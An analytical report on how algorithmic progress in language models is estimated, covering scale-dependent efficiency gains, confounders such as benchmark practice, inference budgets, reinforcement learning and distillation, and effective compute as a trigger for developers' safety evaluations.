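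Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran a similar experiment in which the gain from combining techniques was close to the product of their separate gains. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and added layer normalization, rotary encoding, and FlashAttention, which saves time on the chip but hardly changes the number of operations. In the smaller model, the product of the separate gains was 3.65 and the combined gain was 3.48. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80.

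The combined gain therefore fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues call these techniques "compute-independent" because they helped at both sizes, but a gain that shrinks this fast does depend on scale. They put two other techniques, which both simplify how a model relates tokens to one another, in a "compute-dependent" group. These had gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger one. A gain below 1 means that the technique made training less efficient.

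These last figures are hard to interpret. Both techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so the study's own method should give each a gain of at least 1. The two model sizes are also too few and too close together to establish a trend. A member of the team writes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That conclusion rests mainly on the team's review of earlier work. For example, the team used published translation results to estimate that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain.

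### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested the Transformer's advantage directly. They trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of training removes. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means the remaining loss falls faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

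The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components improve efficiency by about the same factor at every scale in the experiment. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind. The Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute of typical models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

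The other gain that grows with scale came from the Chinchilla rule, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, for dividing compute between model size and training data. It increases parameters and data about equally, whereas the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues took the loss formula by Hoffmann and colleagues as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule, but they didn't test this in an experiment.

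By their formula, the newer rule brings almost no gain at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and about an 18-fold gain at $10^{24}$. The loss under the older rule doesn't follow a simple power law, so this scale dependence differs in kind from the LSTM's. It is unclear how many developers followed the older rule.

To reconstruct total progress, they extrapolated the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute they use to represent 2023:

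$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360.$$

The factor of 352 comes from moving from LSTMs to Transformers under the older rule, and the factor of 3.7 comes from switching to the newer rule. The factor of 2.6 covers everything the researchers treat as constant, which is the newer components and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, a figure they took from other studies. Because the factors multiply, the researchers calculate shares from their logarithms, and the first two factors account for 88% of the total. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the improvements together might give only about a 20-fold gain, so developers with small compute budgets would have gained much less from the same discoveries.

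A 3,360-fold gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. It corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year.

### How compute growth can look like new methods

Take the exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, 0.067 and 0.093. To match the new method at compute $C$, the old method needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$. The efficiency gain $m$ is that amount divided by $C$, so

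$$m(C) \propto C^{0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.39}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

Suppose all developers switch to the new method on the same date, when it gives a typical model a tenfold gain over the old one. If compute then grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier worked example, the gain is 17-fold after one year and 50-fold after three, even though nobody has improved the method since the switch.

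The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference method, and rapid progress relative to an old method doesn't guarantee any progress beyond current ones. Efficiency rises 1.7-fold a year after the switch when measured against the old method, but doesn't rise at all when measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever more compute. These models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

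A time-indexed fit usually assumes one compute slope and one yearly multiplier. Suppose the dataset covers the three years before the switch and the three years after it, with release dates spread evenly and compute varying around its trend by one order of magnitude. The outcome is the logarithm of the loss above the floor. The fit returns an exponent of 0.080, halfway between the true ones. A straight line through a single step in the middle of six years rises by a quarter of the step each year, so the estimated gain is

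$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.067}{0.080} = 0.21$$

orders of magnitude, or 1.6-fold a year.

Over six years this adds up to an 18-fold gain. In reality, methods improved only once, after three years, so extrapolating 1.6-fold a year into the future would be wrong. The fit would also greatly overstate the benefit for small models, since the switch gives only a 1.7-fold gain to a model with a hundredth of the typical compute.

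Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, applies this argument to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Byrnes argues that if the Transformer were $N$ times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 models and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models, Ho and colleagues' method would attribute another tenfold gain to the years in between, even with no change to the algorithms.

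A commenter on the article objected that a dataset with models of many sizes should avoid this error, because the fit should show no progress if newer models are no better than older ones with the same compute. In the example above, this is true for a dataset that starts after the switch, where the yearly gain would be zero. But the 2024 dataset starts in 2012, so it includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

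Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, uses an earlier version of the reconstruction to show that efficiency gains depend heavily on growing compute. In that version, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the historical compute trend (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155-fold with compute frozen at $10^{18}$ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress since then at that scale would be much slower still.

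### How reliable the reconstruction is

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, by the $6ND$ rule. Extrapolating to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP spans almost five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents have a large effect on the result. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curve still passing through the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

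The total has also changed between versions. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the ICML 2026 conference gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for close to 90% of the total in that version too, so their share seems more reliable than the total. That share covers only the improvements that the researchers included.

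The LSTM might do better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs. For example, when Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout, a standard safeguard against memorizing the training data, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. However, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so improvements in handling long text had little chance to show up.

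The twofold estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts models may also be too low. Tillman cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If so, an even larger share of past progress depended on scale.

Better training data is a more serious omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and left it out of the total because published estimates seemed too uncertain. Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Loss isn't comparable across models trained on different data, so they compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten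 fairly easy benchmarks.

At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, and changing the model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. But the Pile, the 2020 dataset used to train Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, did much worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal documents help little with the test questions. This supports the earlier explanation for Gopher's advantage over those two model families.

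Patel and Han conclude that gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But if the compute gains were independent, the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold over six years, and they measured a joint gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Perhaps the gains are smaller at the low compute where the combined 2025 recipe matches the 2019 one, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

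The joint rate is about half the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, including that some improvements help only in larger models or with longer texts. They held the tokenizer fixed, and they don't claim to have picked each year's best recipe and dataset. Methods that mainly keep very large training runs stable also add little to measured compute efficiency.

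Gains from data may not grow with scale, either. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text without harm. Tillman cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. So it isn't safe to extrapolate the 12-fold gain to frontier models, or to assume that every efficiency gain measured at small scale is a lower bound on the gain at larger scale.

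The reconstruction tests a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho, who finds scale dependence plausible. In his review for Epoch AI, he accepts that much measured progress may have come from scaling up a few innovations. But he is wary of relying on a single study that extrapolates so far and doesn't measure post-training. He also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a likelier explanation than old innovations becoming more effective at larger scale.

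### What the gains consist of, and how often developers measure them

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts improvements such as better data, techniques for longer texts, and software that makes better use of the chips in separate categories. He doesn't think efficiency can measure the abilities added by changes like reasoning and multimodality. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

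As a check, he compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about 1/600 of the training cost. He suggests that this might break down over seven years as

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600,$$

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, software optimization and better data, respectively. Only the second and fourth factors clearly reduce the FLOP needed. Together they give 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured. The agreement is weak evidence, since Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total.

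Another commenter objected that the experiments cover only a few innovations and miss many techniques in recent Chinese models, including an optimizer that might add another twofold gain. One of the researchers behind the reconstruction agreed that these techniques matter but replied that they fall outside the period it covers, which ends in 2023. The small gains from individual components are therefore not evidence that progress since 2023 has been slow.

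Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of progress, but argues that how much they do so depends on how often developers update the reference. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold, which includes the benefit of using the new methods at a larger scale.

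To remove that benefit, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods on only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The two estimates differ because of just one year of compute growth.

In the LSTM example, the estimated gain rises with the interval between the switch and the comparison. Comparing the new method with the old one after a year gives a gain of 17-fold instead of 10-fold, while doing so after three months gives about 11-fold. If the new method then becomes the reference, later compute growth adds nothing to the estimate.

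Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, in which case scale dependence would barely inflate their internal estimates. He has no direct evidence of this and wants companies to publish the results of both calculations. His argument doesn't apply to estimates that pool a decade of models, because they don't update their reference every few months. In those estimates, a change such as the switch to the Transformer can still look like steady yearly progress.

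## Other changes that arrive with newer models

In a fit that includes release date, the effect attributed to better methods includes everything that raised scores over the same years. Newer models are trained more on the kinds of questions found in benchmarks, use more computing for each answer, and in many cases have learned from other models. Some of these changes make training more efficient, while others raise scores in other ways.

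The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the error. Let $z$ be a factor that the fit leaves out. Suppose each unit of it adds $c$ points to the score, it grows by $r$ units a year, and it is unrelated to training compute at any given date. The fit then attributes $bg + cr$ points a year to date, so the estimated rate of progress is

$$\hat{g} = g + \frac{cr}{b}.$$

In the worked example, ten times the compute adds 10 points. If another factor added 2 points a year, a threefold annual improvement in methods would look like a 4.8-fold one.

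### Practice at the benchmark's kind of task

Developers increasingly prepare models for the tasks that benchmarks contain. For example, they mix questions and answers into the pretraining text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best scores on common benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions get into the training data. The researchers regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading because a model that has practised a format can outscore one that knows just as much.

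They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N.$$

Here $r$ is the accuracy from guessing, $c_e$ is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to beat guessing, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the gap between newer and older models at equal pretraining compute.

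Newer models were ahead by 7.3 points on MMLU and by 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

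Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps resemble the ones between newer and older models. In the other, they changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), newer models had no significant lead under the usual method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. When the prompt instead listed the answers as options to choose from, newer models led by 11 and 12 points. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the list of options. Memorized test questions would not produce this pattern, so newer models seem to be mainly better at multiple choice.

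Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best scores at each level of compute for models from before and after November 2023, then measured the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning all the models on the same data reduced that area about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K.

This is strong evidence for multiple-choice tests, but the GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 600,000 problems may teach models mathematics as well as the test format. If newer models did better because their developers had added good mathematical text, the adjustment also removes gains from better training data, which count as algorithmic progress.

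Equal scores can also hide some progress. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute, but it is a small model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so with unchanged methods it should have scored somewhat worse.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings for 36 chat models and for five harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Their results don't cover long tasks in which a model must use tools, plan and recover from mistakes. A short round of shared fine-tuning might not make an old model perform as well as a new one on such tasks.

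Developers now prepare models for those tasks too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The comparison covers copied passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This guards against memorized solutions, but a model whose training tasks pass the check can still have had a lot of practice at the benchmark's kind of task.

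Practice may also explain why, in the leaderboard data of Zhang and colleagues, post-training raised the best scores far more on IFEval and MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. A model can learn to follow instructions and set out a solution from relatively few examples. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, which has to come from the pretraining text, and it uses multiple choice, which many recent base models have probably already practised.

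### Compute spent when a model runs

Training compute is fixed once training ends, but a model's score also depends on how much compute it uses on each task. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and agents can try one approach after another. Testers usually limit this compute with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may process on one task.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of much larger budgets. The study ran three generations of models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same software and tools. Models could submit repeatedly, and when a conversation grew too long, a summary replaced its earlier parts. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the largest.

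| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
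| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the budgets less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the sample had only 12 problems, each worth 8 points. On all the benchmarks, a model got credit for its best submission, even if it later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores.

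On a chart of score against training compute, each of these models therefore has a vertical range of possible scores, and where it falls in that range depends on the tester's budget. If an old model's published score comes from a small budget and a new model's from a large one, the fit attributes the effect of the larger budget to better training methods.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam works out to about 6.3 points for each tenfold increase in budget. If testers tripled their budgets every year, scores would rise by about 3 points a year with no change in the models. In the worked example, this would make a threefold yearly improvement in methods look like a sixfold one.

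Keeping the budget small and fixed can cause the opposite error, because newer models make better use of a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues analysed individual tasks from six benchmarks, including a set of cybersecurity challenges, and found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six. Newer models also solved tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. A test with a small budget would miss many of the problems that only the newer models can solve.

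The researchers recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. This removes the effect of larger budgets but keeps the improvement in how well models use them, which results from training. Matching budgets doesn't match compute exactly, because a larger model performs more operations per token. Splitting the budget across ten separate attempts tended to help older models more than newer ones on all five main benchmarks, narrowing the gap between generations.

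Adding the inference compute used in testing to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. A developer trains a model once but runs inference for every task, and the benefit of more inference compute varies too much between benchmarks for a single conversion rate between the two. Increasing inference compute tenfold added about 12 points on FrontierMath and almost nothing on HealthBench.

Tools cause a similar problem. OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, at the same training compute, according to an Epoch AI article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team.

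### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward, such as those with a correct final answer. The compute for this stage counts toward total training compute, but it has recently brought far larger gains per FLOP than more pretraining would have. A fit with one slope for all training compute attributes the extra gains to the date variable.

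The same article compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Reasoning training raised the score from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. This training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Part of the gain comes from o1's longer answers, so the comparison combines the effects of training and inference.

DeepSeek's models provide a cleaner estimate of the compute involved. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same pretraining, followed 25 days later. Epoch AI puts their training compute, including post-training, at $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ and $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a difference of 18%. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, V3 has an ECI score of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7.

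In the LLaMA families, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 8.5 ECI points, converted roughly to this scale. At that rate, the 18% increase from V3 to R1 should add 0.6 points, but the actual gain was 6.6. The other 6 points correspond to a fivefold efficiency gain in less than a month. Much of this is a real improvement in training, but R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its advantage over V3 may be smaller on tasks where correct answers are hard to check.

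The gain may also be partly temporary. According to the article with Google DeepMind, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pretraining compute catches up in roughly three and a half to seven months. After that, it can't keep growing so much faster than total training compute.

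Poor disclosure of training compute adds to the uncertainty. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model from late 2025, Epoch AI assumes that the extra post-training took between 1% and 100% as much compute as training the original model, so the total could be from $3 \times 10^{24}$ to $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If compute estimates for recent models are too low, the effect of the missing compute would look like algorithmic progress.

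### Compute spent on other models

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student all take compute. The student's FLOP count usually includes only the last of these.

Leaving the teacher model's training out of a distilled model's compute total can omit a large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind. Meta used a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models. A related practice is to train a model on text that another model wrote. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Including that compute would raise the total by only 0.1 orders of magnitude,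 but would still leave out the training of GPT-4o, which wrote the text. Compute totals also tend to omit reward models, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

All these omissions make the final model look more efficient than it is. As distillation becomes more common, they also inflate the estimated yearly rate of progress. However, adding the teacher's full training compute can overcorrect. For example, a student trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might learn from a teacher trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ and perform as well as an ordinary model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$. The student is five times as efficient as the ordinary model when only its own compute is counted, but adding the teacher's compute brings its total to more than four times the ordinary model's.

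Whether to include the teacher's training compute depends on the question. Only a developer with access to a teacher can produce the student with little more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. The teacher may also have other students and its own paying users, so attributing all of its compute to one student would be misleading.

Distillation probably matters most for small models. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. But not every efficient model depends on a teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ECI of any model when it came out in June 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its training involved no larger or more expensive model.

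Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores because their developers disclosed too little. If such a model scores well because of better methods, its compute estimate will be too high. A fit that relies on these estimates is therefore partly circular and understates algorithmic progress.

### The acceleration around 2024

Reasoning models arrived just as progress on several measures sped up. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterward. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. A line with one bend outperformed a straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. METR's time horizons show a similar change. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change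 in the METR trend* reports that a bent line also fits those data better when a random fifth of the points is missing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted these three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In the data from September 2026, reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year and other models gain 6.

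The earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out. It required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. In the newer data, the line for reasoning models begins 4.7 points above the other line, and the two cross in early February 2024 when extended backward. A jump in September can therefore look like a bend several months earlier, so the fit is poor evidence that anything changed in April.

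Comparing models released at the same time gives better evidence that reasoning training caused the jump. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best new model without reasoning training, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2, a gap that calendar time can't explain.

It is harder to tell which part of the change was responsible. Epoch AI notes that greater use of inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, which may limit the benefit of the new methods. But the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

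None of these fits includes training compute, so a faster rise in capability isn't necessarily a faster rise in efficiency. If frontier compute grew fourfold a year throughout and a tenfold increase in compute was always worth 8.5 ECI points, compute accounts for roughly 5 points a year. Attributing the rest to efficiency gives an improvement of about 1.4-fold a year along the first line and 12-fold along the second. A fit with one constant yearly rate would land in between and be wrong for both periods. The 12-fold figure also includes the effects of longer answers, benchmark practice and any speedup in compute growth.

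### Different developers, different dates

The frontier trend combines developers whose scores rose at different times. The table shows the ECI scores of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Developer | From | To | ECI scores | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 129.1 to 142.7 | 37 |
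| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 119.5 to 134.3 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 134.3 to 141.8 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 141.8 to 150.0 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 23 |

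OpenAI's scores barely rose for 17 months, jumped by almost 14 points in four months, and then climbed steadily. Anthropic's scores were already rising quickly before its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rose fastest over short periods around that release and again in 2026. Choosing where to divide the series after seeing the scores exaggerates such contrasts, and most of the recent scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way. The difference between the two developers before late 2024 is probably too large to be explained by these two problems.

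The highest score rose slowly before reasoning models, gaining only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Anthropic's own best score rose by more than 5 points between August 2023 and the release of Claude 3 Opus, but this was mostly catching up with GPT-4. GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time, about 3 points above the line Epoch later fitted to the non-reasoning models. Starting the series with it flattens the early trend and makes the later acceleration look larger.

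A single yearly efficiency term fits these histories poorly. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro rises by 11.4 points a year and puts OpenAI's best model of August 2024 at about 142, 13 points too high. Adding a constant term for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues did, wouldn't fix this, because OpenAI's advantage changed within a few months. A fit could include a separate jump for reasoning training, but its date would have to differ by developer. The jump would also combine the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers unless researchers tested old and new models at matched budgets.

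## Developers' measurements of loss and effective compute

Unlike most outside researchers, developers know their own compute figures and can retrain an older training recipe at any size their compute allows, so they can calculate effective compute directly from pretraining loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities, and both companies published loss curves in late 2026.

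### Calculating effective compute from loss

The developer trains a reference recipe at several scales and fits a curve to the losses:

$$L = E + A\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

It then measures the new model's loss on the same held-out text and solves for the compute at which the reference recipe would have reached that loss:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = 10^{22}\left(\frac{A}{L - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

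The compute-equivalent gain is the new model's effective compute divided by its actual compute. Both figures cover only pretraining because the loss is the base model's.

Suppose that a 2023 recipe has $E = 1.6$, $A = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ on web text (all the numbers here are made up). Its loss is 2.40 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 2.10 at $10^{24}$. A new model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP reaches 2.04. The effective compute is

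$$10^{22} \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.44}\right)^{10} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{24},$$

so the new recipe has a gain of 3.9.

The table repeats the calculation for the same new model with an older reference recipe, and then with code as the test text.

| Reference recipe | Test text | $E$, $A$, $\alpha$ | New model's loss | Effective compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Web text | 1.6, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.04 | $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.9 |
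| 2021 | Web text | 1.6, 0.85, 0.085 | 2.04 | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 23 |
| 2023 | Code | 0.6, 0.6, 0.12 | 0.86 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 11 |

The older reference recipe gives a larger gain because it uses compute less efficiently, especially at large scale. The gain is larger on code than on web text because, in this example, the new recipe's training data contain more code. All three figures are correct, so an effective-compute figure means little without its reference recipe and test text.

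Small errors in the loss also matter. If the new model's loss on web text were 2.03 instead of 2.04, the gain over the 2023 recipe would be 5.0 instead of 3.9.

Extrapolating the reference curve to frontier scale is a bigger problem. If the researchers had assumed a floor of 1.5 instead of 1.6 and fitted a curve through the same losses at $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the new model's gain would hardly change, at 3.7. But for a much stronger model with a loss of 1.85, effective compute would fall by about half, from $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The data between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP might not be precise enough to show which floor is right.

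### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to warn early, with a safety margin of about sixfold in effective compute.

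OpenAI chose a smaller multiple in the December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

In the worked example from earlier sections, frontier compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. At that rate, effective compute doubles in a little over three months and quadruples in almost seven.

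The choice of reference recipe can determine whether a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for testing. If loss on web text falls from 2.04 to 1.985, effective compute rises 3.8-fold relative to the 2023 recipe in the table and 4.8-fold relative to the 2021 recipe, and only the 4.8-fold increase would trigger the tests.

Reasoning training creates a larger discrepancy. DeepSeek-R1 shares its pretraining with DeepSeek-V3, so the two models have the same effective compute when it is calculated from pretraining loss. But R1's lead over V3 on the ECI is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, handled this better. It kept the multiple of four but applied it to performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. It also lengthened the interval for fine-tuning improvements to six months.

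OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, which instead covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy and agents that substantially advance the state of the art. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, centres on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months, regardless of any compute ratio.

### OpenAI's loss curve

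In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity for 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a level that KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) associates with fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

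METR researchers Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. METR now estimates the speedup at fourfold to tenfold, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

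The early rate is low because OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4. Of the models released between those two, only GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, and it was a much larger model. So most of the decline in loss before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the line with a slope of 0.022 averages that early drop with a long plateau.

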